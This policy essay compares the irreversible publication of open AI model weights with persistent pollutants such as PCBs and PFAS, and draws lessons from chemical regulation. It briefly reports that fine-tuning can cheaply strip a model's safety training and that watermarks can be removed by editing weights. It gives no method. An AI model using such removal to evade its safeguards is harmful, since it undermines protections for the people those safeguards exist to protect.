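# Regulating the Irreversible Release of Open Model Weights: What the Rules for Persistent Pollutants Can Teach

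## Open model weights and persistent pollutants

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they are enough to run the model. A developer that publishes them creates an open-weight model, which anyone can download, use and change. Unlike launching an online service, publishing weights cannot be undone, because the developer cannot get the copies back. Chemical regulators have worked on a related problem since the 1970s, because some industrial substances remain in soil, water, air and living bodies for decades after factories stop making them. A government deciding whether to regulate the release of weights could learn from that experience, including the mistakes.

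### What publishing the weights changes

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. In training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a set of files containing the weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts. The gpt-oss-120b model, which OpenAI published in August 2025, has roughly 120 billion weights and runs on a single high-end chip.

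Anyone who has the files can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change what it does. This costs far less than training a new model. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Users also merge models or compress them to run on cheaper machines. The resulting models are all derivative models, and people can make them without the original developer's help or knowledge.

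"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers that publish weights withhold the training data, and often the training code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model. Many also attach licence conditions. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that these conditions restrain much, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence expressly prohibits. The weights are the part that matters for a rule on irreversible release, because they are enough for a stranger to run the model and repurpose it.

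Developers of the leading closed models keep the weights on servers they control. Users reach these models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Because every request goes through the developer's systems, the developer can watch for abuse, limit how fast people use the model, close accounts, improve the safeguards and shut the model down. Toh and Jain conclude that a developer loses all of these powers over a copy once somebody downloads it.

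Releasing a model's weights ends some of the developer's controls and weakens others. The developer can no longer monitor use or close a user's account, because a downloaded copy runs on the user's own machine and sends nothing back. The developer can still publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Motivated people can still find a copy that somebody has saved or uploaded elsewhere.

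*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues do not report a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, so the comparison shows that OpenAI could not withdraw the model, but not that this caused harm.

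Hosting a model does not guarantee control over it either. Toh and Jain also cite researchers who stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. Theft of the weights could turn a closed model into something like an open one, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. The host still has a chance to act on a problem after discovering it.

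Bengio and colleagues state plainly that releases of open weights are irreversible and that nobody can roll back all the existing copies. People with an interest in open release accept this too. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models, wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release "one-directional". A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it cannot recall every copy once they are published. This is a stronger argument for care before release than for refusing release altogether, because waiting deprives people of a model they would have used in the meantime.

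### What open weights are good for

Regulating open model weights can sacrifice considerable benefits, which come from the same source as the risk. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues listed five properties that distinguish open-weight models, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats the list. Three are broader access, more freedom to customise, and the ability to run and adapt the model locally. The other two are that the developer cannot rescind access and cannot monitor use. A rule that ensured developers could do both would generally remove much of the first three.

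Bengio and colleagues credit open weights with several benefits. Groups that could never pay to train a capable model can study one and build on it, which matters most in poorer regions that might otherwise go without. Developers can adapt models to minority languages, or to tasks such as legal drafting. People can keep sensitive data on their own devices. More outsiders can look for flaws, although Bengio and colleagues add that this does not guarantee anyone will find them. The benefits grow when the developer also shares training data, code and documentation.

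Tse and colleagues sort the benefits of open weights under four headings: transparency and oversight, research, adoption and innovation, and the diffusion of power. They note that some research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires direct access to the weights, and that security teams investigating an attack can run an open-weight model on their own infrastructure without depending on a few closed providers. Casper and colleagues give the example of the independent safety research that followed when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model.

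The size of these benefits, in money or welfare, is much less clear. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and relied instead on research about open-source software and open science. The overall judgment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is that, for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues repeat that judgment but drop the condition about capability, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

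It is also becoming harder to satisfy. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Ten weeks before that release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Moonshot's results on general benchmarks do not show whether that gap has closed. Still, the open-weight models of 2026 are far more capable than the small research models for which many open-release practices were developed.

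### Pollutants that outlast their production

Persistence is how long a substance lasts in the environment. Scientists usually express it as a half-life, the time it takes for half of a given amount to break down. After *n* half-lives, (1/2)ⁿ of the original amount remains, so if a pesticide has a half-life of ten years in soil, an eighth of it is still there thirty years after the last spraying. Persistence by itself does no damage (sand is persistent, for example), so regulators worry about it in combination with other properties. A persistent organic pollutant (POP) is a carbon-based chemical that lasts, builds up in living things, travels far and does harm.

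DDT is the best-known POP. Armies used this cheap insecticide in the Second World War against the lice that carry typhus, and health services then sprayed it against malarial mosquitoes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled nearly all uses in 1972, after biologists linked DDT to thinning eggshells in birds of prey. But DDT and its breakdown product DDE stay in soil and body fat, and three decades later American health officials still found DDE in the blood of most people they tested.

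Polychlorinated biphenyls, or PCBs, are oily compounds that insulate well and hardly burn, which made them useful in electrical equipment. The United States ended their manufacture in the late 1970s. By then General Electric had discharged them from two factories into the Hudson River for about thirty years, and they had settled in the mud. The company dredged about 2.7 million cubic yards of sediment between 2009 and 2015, but New York State still advises people to limit or avoid eating fish from much of the river.

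Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) persist in the atmosphere, but they are not POPs because they do not build up in living things. From about 1930 they replaced refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. CFCs are chemically inert, which made them safe to use in homes but also lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine that destroys ozone. Industrial countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996. But CFC-12, a common type, stays in the air for about a century, and the scientists who advise governments on the ozone layer expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level only around 2066.

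PFAS are thousands of fluorinated chemicals that resist heat, water and grease. Manufacturers put them in non-stick pans, raincoats, food packaging and firefighting foam. According to the 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont saw signs around 1961 that low doses enlarged the livers of rats, and the company suppressed the evidence. Another manufacturer, 3M, stopped most production of one of these chemicals, PFOS, by 2002, and the average level in Americans' blood has since fallen by more than 85 percent. Ending production greatly reduced people's exposure but did not remove the PFOS already in groundwater near factories and airfields. It scarcely breaks down, so people keep drinking it unless somebody filters it out.

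### Four sets of rules

Two of the main responses are domestic laws, counting the European Union as a single jurisdiction. The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 let the EPA require tests of industrial chemicals and restrict them, but Congress allowed roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market to remain without review. Amendments in 2016 required the agency to begin evaluating those older chemicals and to make a finding on the risk of each new chemical before its maker may sell it. Under the EU's REACH regulation of 2006, companies must register a chemical and supply data about its hazards before they make or import it in large amounts, a principle known as "no data, no market". EU authorities can also restrict the most worrying substances or require specific authorisation for them.

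The other two are treaties. Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention in 2001 to eliminate or restrict POPs, starting with twelve that included DDT and PCBs. An expert committee reviews candidates for the list, which now has more than thirty entries. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to cut, and later to end, production of CFCs and other chemicals that destroy ozone. Every UN member state has joined it.

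### Earlier comparisons between AI and hazardous substances

Several writers have compared AI to substances of this kind, for different purposes. Leigh Dodds (2020) presented *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* as a thought experiment. REACH appealed to Dodds partly because companies that register the same substance share their test results, which reduces animal testing and splits the cost. Dodds imagined that makers of facial recognition systems or self-driving cars might register them, test them by agreed protocols and share the data. After a period, others might also gain the right to reuse the trained models, and on this point the analogy with chemical law favours more openness.

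Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, compared machine learning to asbestos, which builders found extremely useful, put everywhere out of sight and then struggled to remove. He worried that people would build machine learning into larger systems without understanding why it works, and then forget where they had put it. He proposed a kind of inventory, with important data sets and algorithms placed in escrow so that researchers could fill in the missing explanations.

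The 2026 essay on forever chemicals is mostly about measurement. Its author recalls that American agencies in the 1970s reached very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they started from different assumptions about the effects of low doses. For AI, the author recommends separating the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of how much risk to accept, and watching for harms that accumulate slowly. The author also concedes that the analogy has limits. Small changes to a model can alter how safe it is, and restricting systems that produce text and images raises questions of free expression that restricting industrial chemicals does not. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025) had the simpler aim of urging action before harms become permanent. Its guest was Rob Bilott, a lawyer who has fought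 chemical companies over PFAS for nearly three decades.

All of these comparisons concern AI in general. A biased hiring tool can do slow, cumulative harm whether or not its weights are public, and a company that hosts it can switch it off. Zittrain comes closest to the problem of open weights, because asbestos is hard to clean up, but even there the trouble is finding the material and taking it out of buildings, which is at least possible. The narrower comparison starts from one shared feature, that neither the producer nor a regulator can retrieve what is already at large, and it still has to be built. A government that wanted to turn it into a rule would have to take these steps, each of which has some counterpart in chemical regulation:

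1. Check where the comparison holds and where it fails, including what happened when developers tried to withdraw weights.
2. Write the criteria that decide which models the rule covers, as chemical regulators did with numerical limits for persistence.
3. Decide who must produce the evidence before a release.
4. Test the model in the forms that other people could give it.
5. Decide whether the developer may release the weights, must proceed in stages, may give only restricted access, or must keep them private.
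6. Find legal powers that reach the publication of a file.
7. Settle what to do about weights that are already public.
8. Agree rules with other countries, since people anywhere can download what a developer publishes in one of them.

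## Checking where the comparison holds and where it fails

Chemical regulators assess a pollutant's properties one at a time. Open weights could share some of these properties and not others, so each property needs its own check, starting with persistence.

### Why persistence matters by itself

Suppose factories release a substance at a steady rate of *E* tonnes a year, while the amount already in the environment breaks down at a rate proportional to its size. If *N* is the amount present, then

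*dN/dt* = *E* − *kN*

where *dN/dt* is the speed at which the amount changes and *k* is the breakdown rate, which equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the half-life. The amount rises until breakdown keeps pace with release, which happens at *N* = *E/k*.

If factories release 100 tonnes of a substance a year and its half-life is two months, *k* is about 4.16 per year and the amount settles at about 24 tonnes. If the half-life is 20 years, *k* is about 0.035 and the amount settles at about 2,900 tonnes, 120 times as much. Recovery also takes 120 times as long. A year after the factories close, less than 2 percent of the short-lived substance remains, compared with 97 percent of the long-lived one. The long-lived substance takes about 66 years to fall by 90 percent. Early monitoring is also misleading, because five years after production starts the long-lived substance has reached only a sixth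 of its eventual level.

Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, ran a fuller version of this calculation, with separate compartments for air, surface ocean and soil. They compared hypothetical chemicals with half-lives of 2 days and 2,000 days, released at the same rate. The amounts of the short-lived chemicals levelled off after 20 days. The long-lived ones took between 33 and 48.5 years to level off, and by then their total amount was more than 500 times greater than that of the short-lived ones. In a second run, emissions rose for ten years and then fell for ten. The amount of the short-lived chemical rose and fell with emissions, while the long-lived one kept accumulating for more than four years after emissions began to fall.

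Cousins and colleagues argue that high persistence should be enough to justify regulating a chemical, even if nobody has shown that it is toxic. They reason that toxicologists can test only for effects they have thought of. In 1973 the chemist James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in the air, concluded that they posed "no conceivable hazard", because nobody yet knew that they could destroy ozone. A ban soon ends contamination by a short-lived chemical, but contamination by a persistent one continues for decades, and people can clean up only the worst spots. Persistence therefore serves as a stand-in for harms that are still unknown. As far as Cousins and colleagues knew, every jurisdiction also required evidence of another hazardous property before regulating a persistent chemical.

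Critics reply that sand and water are persistent too. *Is Persistence a Hazard?* (Scheringer and Cousins, 2026) answers that nearly all organic chemicals, leaving polymers aside, do harm at some dose. Persistence keeps raising the dose, while estimates of the safe dose tend to fall. In 2002 West Virginia's drinking-water guideline for PFOA, one of the PFAS, was 150 micrograms per litre. The later federal limit is 4 nanograms per litre, which is 37,500 times lower. This is a good answer for chemicals, but it depends on a fact about toxicity as well as on persistence, and a defender of open weights can fairly ask what the equivalent fact about models would be.

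### Counting copies of a model

To apply the equation to a model, let *N* be the number of copies of its weights, *E* the rate at which people make new copies, and *k* the rate at which they delete or lose old ones. The first difficulty is that *E* is not under the developer's control. Closing every factory brings the release of new PCBs close to zero, whereas anyone who has a copy of the weights can make more. If each copy leads on average to *b* new copies a year, the equation becomes

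*dN/dt* = (*b* − *k*)*N*

and the number of copies grows or shrinks exponentially, depending on whether *b* is larger than *k*. To take invented numbers, suppose people delete half of all copies each year, so that *k* is 0.693, and each copy leads to one new one, so that *b* is 1. The number of copies then grows by about 36 percent a year with no further action by the developer. On this point weights are more like an invasive species than a pollutant. Real models lose their popularity, so *b* falls over time and growth stops at some point.

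The total number of copies is also a poor guide to risk. Halving the PCBs in a river roughly halves the amount consumed by people who regularly eat its fish, but deleting half the copies of a model makes almost no difference to someone who needs only one. A takedown therefore mainly affects casual users, who may not look beyond the best-known site.

As for *k*, files do not break down as molecules do. When a disk fails or someone erases it, a perfect copy on another disk can replace the lost file. The use of a model does decline as people move to better ones, so it makes sense to think of two half-lives, a long one for the files and a shorter one for their use. Both would be hard to measure. Download counts are not enough, because automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly, and one downloaded copy may serve thousands of people.

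### What happened when developers withdrew weights

Past attempts to withdraw weights give some idea of how small *k* is in practice. In February 2023 Meta announced the language model LLaMA and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted the files on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, without much success. The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, describes a leaked version as "in wide circulation". Meta had never meant to publish the weights, so this was more a failure of containment than a failed recall. The leak suggests that giving files to many approved people offers much less protection than keeping them on the developer's own servers.

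WizardLM-2 is a clearer case. A team at Microsoft published this language model in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. In a statement that Android Authority reproduced, the team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for offensive or harmful output. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, but Microsoft could no longer test it before outsiders had copies.

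The New York company Runway took the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, nearly two years after its release. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and the database its training drew on had contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an academic had recently asked Runway why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, so it may not have been trying to stop misuse. If it was, the removal had little effect, because Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page, run by a volunteer, offers a copy last updated nine days after the deletion and lists 2.36 million downloads.

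Microsoft tried again to withdraw a model in 2025. On 25 August it released VibeVoice, which turns text into conversations of up to 90 minutes between as many as four synthetic voices. On 5 September it removed the code, explaining on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It also took down the larger version of the model but still links to the weights of a smaller one, so the withdrawal was only partial. Somebody had uploaded a copy of the larger version by 4 September, and a collection called *vibevoice-models* links to it. According to the collection's description, the copies keep Microsoft's watermark and its spoken notice that the audio is artificial. That is some comfort, but Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove such labelling by fine-tuning a model or editing its weights.

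Hosting platforms run into the same problem when they act on their own initiative. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hugging Face removed one derivative model that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, while many others without safeguards stayed up. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how, after another site, Civitai, deleted models that imitate real people, users moved them to Hugging Face under bland names and built a separate index for finding them.

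Unlike released weights, a hosted model can be withdrawn and later restored. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company switched both off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department then lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July.

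We can't estimate from these cases how often removal fails, because journalists write about popular models, and a model that nobody wanted would probably vanish without anyone noticing. Nor did anyone measure whether misuse fell after a removal, though it may have fallen among casual users. But a regulator would worry most about models that many people want, and removal failed in all the cases involving such models. How long a model was online seems to have mattered little, since a few hours were enough for people to copy WizardLM-2.

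That speed sets model weights apart from persistent chemicals. In the example of the substance with a 20-year half-life, a government that stopped production after one year would have allowed only about 98 of the eventual 2,900 tonnes to accumulate. Chemical regulators often acted far too late, but they could have prevented most of the damage by acting early. A government that acts on a popular model a week after its release is already too late. This strengthens the case for control before release more than persistence alone does.

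### Travel, transformation and build-up

Persistent chemicals such as PCBs have reached Antarctica and the Mariana Trench, far from any factory. Downloaded models cross borders much more easily. According to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026), Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, an American company. The figure doesn't measure where the users live, but it would be surprising if most of them were in China. Models also differ from chemicals in that they don't become diluted as they spread, because each download is a complete copy.

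The ease with which model weights cross borders strengthens the case for acting at the point of release, because customs officers cannot stop a file afterwards. But it weakens the case for any one country acting alone, because its residents can download whatever developers elsewhere publish. A country that banned ozone-destroying chemicals was also still exposed to other countries' emissions, but each tonne of CFCs it did not produce slightly reduced the damage to the ozone layer. Blocking one model, however, may achieve nothing if a developer abroad publishes a similar one the following month.

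Chemicals also change into other chemicals, much as model weights can be modified into derivative models. Many PFAS break down only as far as perfluoroalkyl acids, which then stay in the environment indefinitely. *Short-chain perfluoroalkyl acids*, a study of how to regulate these end products under REACH, suggests that the same regulation also cover the substances that turn into them. EU authorities similarly classed the flame retardant deca-BDE as very persistent partly because of what it turns into.

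This match supports judging a release by what it is likely to become, but it is a loose one. Chemistry limits what a molecule can turn into, and the process usually ends in something stable that a laboratory can identify, whereas people choose what to do with a model and can keep changing one another's versions. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety evaluation of the original model does not carry over to these descendants, and that the gap widens with each generation. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Derivative models therefore strengthen the case for scrutiny before release, but they also make it harder for that scrutiny to be complete.

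The third resemblance is the weakest. Some pollutants build up in the body and become more concentrated at each step of the food chain. The nearest equivalent is that other software comes to depend on a model. Tse and colleagues point out that if thousands of applications rely on a few open models, a bias or security flaw in one of those models can cause failures in many places at once.

This build-up of dependence is easier to reverse than the build-up of pollutants in body fat. A company can replace one model with another, at some expense, but people can't choose to remove the PCBs from their own tissue. Dependence is also a problem with hosted models, where access can end more abruptly. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June, every application that relied on them lost them at once, whereas a company running open weights would have kept a working copy. On balance, dependence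 does little to support stricter rules for open weights in particular. It is a better argument for telling users about flaws quickly and tracking which models important software relies on.

### Where weights are unlike pollutants

Spreading PCBs around the world took factories, raw materials and decades of sales, whereas spreading a model takes only storage space and an internet connection. Nobody can therefore slow a model's spread later by restricting supplies or raising prices. Removing persistent chemicals is expensive (Cousins and colleagues cite an estimate of up to €75.3 billion for PCB contamination in the European Union between 1971 and 2018), but governments can at least pay to clean up the worst sites. Copies of a model have no worst site to clean up, and a government that paid to remove most of them would achieve very little. The ease of copying therefore strengthens the case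 for control before release.

Human choice, however, matters more with weights than with pollutants. Weights on a disk do nothing until somebody runs them, while PCBs in a fish harm whoever eats it, whatever anyone intended. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing software Drupal, uses this difference to argue for open release. He argues that a model only produces outputs. The people who build it into a product decide which data and tools it can reach and which actions need a person's approval, and users decide whether to misuse it. Buytaert would give each of them duties that match what they control, just as road safety law has separate rules for carmakers, drivers and the bars that serve them. Governments would then seldom need to block publication.

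This argument is persuasive for most harms, and it weakens the case for control before release. A regulator can still fine a bank that lets a model approve loans unfairly. The argument is much weaker for someone who runs the model on their own computer and means to do damage, because that person is both product builder and user, and nobody else can refuse a permission or check a log. Buytaert accepts that if a model made mass-casualty harm much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had made such harm much easier, though he thought one eventually would. So he and advocates of stricter rules disagree largely about how severe the harm could be and how soon it could happen, and much less about whether release can be undone.

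Models also become obsolete, whereas PCBs stay just as toxic when chemists invent something new. People who want to do harm will generally prefer the best model they can get, and defenders have time to prepare for what an older one can do. If everyone will have an equally dangerous model in a year anyway, blocking a release delays the danger by about a year. That weakens the case for permanent bans and fits better with delaying release.

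The obsolescence of old models is only partly reassuring. A model that could help somebody make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2036, even if newer models do it better, and new tools or further training may get more out of the same weights in the meantime. A model can also fall out of use because a more dangerous one has replaced it, which does not make people safer. And old models do stay in use when they are cheap and familiar, as the surviving copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 illustrates. Obsolescence reduces the marginal risk of an old release, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do, but it does not necessarily reduce the total risk.

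The benefits of open weights spread along with the copies, which is perhaps the most awkward difference for anyone borrowing from chemical law. PCBs that leaked from an electrical transformer into a river were no longer useful, so regulators could aim to keep the benefit while stopping the leak. Cousins and colleagues propose this approach for essential uses of persistent chemicals, through measures such as collection and recycling. With open weights, the escaped copy is itself the useful product, and defenders are among its users. In July 2026 Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in after commercial models blocked its requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A hosted model is the closest equivalent to a sealed transformer, and it keeps many of the benefits but loses those that depend on having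 the files.

All this weakens the case for control before release, or at least makes mistakes more harmful. Manufacturers can often find a substitute for a chemical that a regulator wrongly blocks, but wrongly blocking a model may deprive a very large number of people who would each have used it differently, and the regulator will never hear from most of them. Weights may also count as protected expression in some countries, which would make a ban harder to defend in court.

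The last difference is that the argument from persistence covers a larger share of models than of chemicals. Cousins and colleagues expected their approach to catch only a small subset of the organic chemicals on the market, because most chemicals break down. But every release of weights that people want to keep is effectively permanent, including small models made for teaching, and Toh and Jain note that public repositories already hold millions of models.

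The premise that nearly everything is toxic at some dose also carries over only partly. It fits fairly well for harms that come from volume, such as spam or fake explicit images, where more copies in more hands probably mean more harm. But a million copies of a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon are no more help than one copy, so the premise fails for the gravest harms. A rule that covered models only because their release is permanent would include an enormous number of harmless ones. The criteria for coverage therefore have to identify the models that could do serious damage, and permanence is the reason to examine those models before their developers publish them.

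## Writing the criteria that decide which models are covered

Chemists can measure how long a substance lasts, but experiments can't determine how long is too long, so negotiators and officials had to choose a limit. They also had to decide what else must be true of a substance before the law applies to it. Whoever drafts a rule for model weights faces the same two choices.

### The chemical thresholds

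A government that wants to add a chemical to the global list of POPs must first show that the chemical meets the four screening criteria in the Stockholm Convention's *Annex D*: persistence, build-up in living things (bioaccumulation), long-distance travel and harm. REACH has one test for substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) and another for those that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB). The thresholds for both are in Annex XIII, which *Commission Regulation (EU) No 253/2011* (2011) rewrote.

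| Property | Stockholm Convention | REACH: PBT | REACH: vPvB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | Over 2 months | Over 60 days (sea) or 40 days (fresh or estuarine) | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in sediment | Over 6 months | Over 180 days (sea) or 120 days (fresh or estuarine) | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | Over 6 months | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Bioconcentration factor | Over 5,000 | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 |
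| Long-distance travel | Evidence required; half-life in air over 2 days if the chemical travels largely by air | Not required | Not required |
| Harm | Evidence of harm, or data showing the potential for it | Toxicity, for example long-term effects on aquatic life below 0.01 mg per litre | Not required |

A substance counts as persistent if it exceeds any one of the half-life limits. The bioconcentration factor is the concentration of a chemical in a fish or other aquatic animal divided by the concentration in the surrounding water. If the factor is 5,000, a fish in water containing 1 nanogram of the chemical per litre ends up with about 5,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight.

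The table makes both laws look more mechanical than they are. The treaty sets numerical thresholds for persistence and bioaccumulation, but it leaves harm, and most of the test for travel, to judgment. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) left those two criteria out of its tool for identifying hazardous pesticides, and the FAO's *Pesticide Registration Toolkit* describes them as "to some extent subjective". Governments may also argue that a chemical that meets none of the half-life thresholds is "otherwise sufficiently persistent".

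Under REACH, experts weigh all the available evidence against the thresholds, including evidence about what a substance turns into. The fish data alone would have missed BCPS, an industrial chemical with a bioconcentration factor in fish of only 82, but monitoring data showed that it was accumulating in people. The authorities classed it as very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) in 2023, according to ECHA's *Weight-of-evidence in PBT assessment* (2023), a list of cases from the European Chemicals Agency. Fish can shed such chemicals through their gills, whereas animals that breathe air cannot easily exhale them. Advisers had already complained that the earlier criteria missed substances that build up in mammals but not in fish, according to the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency.

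Companies do not have to run every test on every substance. ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment Part C* (2017) describes a sequence that generally applies when a company makes or imports at least 10 tonnes of a substance a year. The company starts with cheap screening data and can stop if they show no sign of persistence or bioaccumulation. Otherwise, it must run more expensive tests or, where it meets strict conditions on exposure, treat the substance "as if" it were PBT or vPvB. The second option lets the company avoid some testing by accepting the consequences of a bad result.

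### Acting without proof of harm

The vPvB test requires no evidence of toxicity because the law treats extreme build-up as a substitute for proof of harm. Annex I of REACH, as reproduced by REACH Online, explains that regulators cannot estimate the long-term effects of PBT and vPvB substances, or long-term exposure to them, reliably enough to use the ordinary method of assessment, which compares the amount people encounter with an amount believed to be safe. ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment Chapter R.11* (2017) adds that such substances may do long-term harm even if laboratory tests find no toxicity. Cousins and colleagues make a similar argument about persistence.

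This is a hazard-based rule. A hazard is harm a substance can cause, while the risk also depends on how likely people are to encounter enough of it to be harmed. Risk-based rules allow a dangerous substance if users can keep exposure low enough.

The campaign group ChemSec prefers hazard-based rules for the most harmful chemicals. Its *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026) argues that nobody knows where all these chemicals go and, like Scheringer and Cousins, points to falling estimates of the safe dose. Its example is bisphenol A, an ingredient of plastics. The EU's food safety agency set a tolerable daily intake in 2006, cut it tenfold in 2015, and cut it again by a factor of 20,000 in 2023. ChemSec also claims that there is no example of the EU acting too early or too forcefully on a harmful chemical. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a useful product that never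 reached the market would leave little trace.

Critics object that a yes-or-no hazard category treats very different things alike. Doe, Boobis and colleagues point out in *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk controversy* (2021) that chemicals in the same cancer category can differ in potency by a factor of up to ten million. They would replace the two categories with several bands or a continuous scale. They also quote Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which warned that a shift towards hazard-based rules would produce an "inherently arbitrary and inconsistent" system. One of the ten co-authors works for the pesticide maker Syngenta, which has an interest in looser rules, but that doesn't affect the point about potency.

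Doe and colleagues accept a yes-or-no category where regulators cannot identify a harmless level of exposure. REACH's rules for vPvB substances are based on roughly the assumption that no such level can be identified, so their criticism applies more strongly to the cancer categories than to the persistence rules.

A rule on weights can draw on both sides of this dispute. ChemSec recommends hazard-based rules where exposure is difficult to assess or control, as it is with a public download. A regulator cannot plausibly approve a release on the condition that only careful people obtain the files. But models differ at least as much in what they can do as carcinogens differ in potency. A sensible rule would therefore assume that the weights will reach people who want to misuse them, and would grade models by how much they would help those people.

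### One substance or a whole class

A regulator can list dangerous substances one by one or list a whole class at once. Individual listings are easier to defend because each has its own evidence, but they encourage regrettable substitution, in which a manufacturer replaces a banned substance with a similar one that proves just as harmful.

PFOA is the standard example. DuPont used it to make non-stick coatings, and American manufacturers agreed in 2006 to phase it out by 2015. DuPont's replacement, sold as GenX, leaves the human body faster than PFOA but is also extremely persistent. Researchers later found GenX in the Cape Fear River in North Carolina and in drinking water downstream. Governments did not add PFOA to the Stockholm Convention until 2019, and by then regulators were already worried about GenX, which the EU put on its list of substances of very high concern that same year.

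A compromise is to list a group of closely related chemicals. In 2026 the EU classed a family of PFAS with between 9 and 21 carbon atoms as POPs, according to the French campaign group Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques* (2026). PFOA has eight carbon atoms, so a manufacturer can no longer escape the rule by making the molecule slightly longer. It can still try a shorter or differently structured molecule, as DuPont did.

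The proposed EU restriction on all PFAS would go much further. It defines the class by a shared fluorinated structure and covers around 14,000 chemicals, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. Five national authorities announced the plan in July 2021 and submitted it in January 2023. ECHA's risk committee adopted its final opinion in March 2026, and its socio-economic committee followed on 19 November. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* puts the formal evaluation at almost five and a half years. Both committees support a broad restriction, but according to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*, the risk committee favours a full ban on scientific grounds, while the socio-economic committee prefers a ban with exemptions for particular uses. The European Commission still has to turn this into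 law, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that it expects legislation early in 2027.

Regulating a whole class is therefore slow too, at least when the class already includes thousands of products that people rely on. Meanwhile, many PFAS remain outside any rule, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). The audit also found that a third of member states carry out no checks on existing PFAS restrictions, a problem that a wider definition would not fix.

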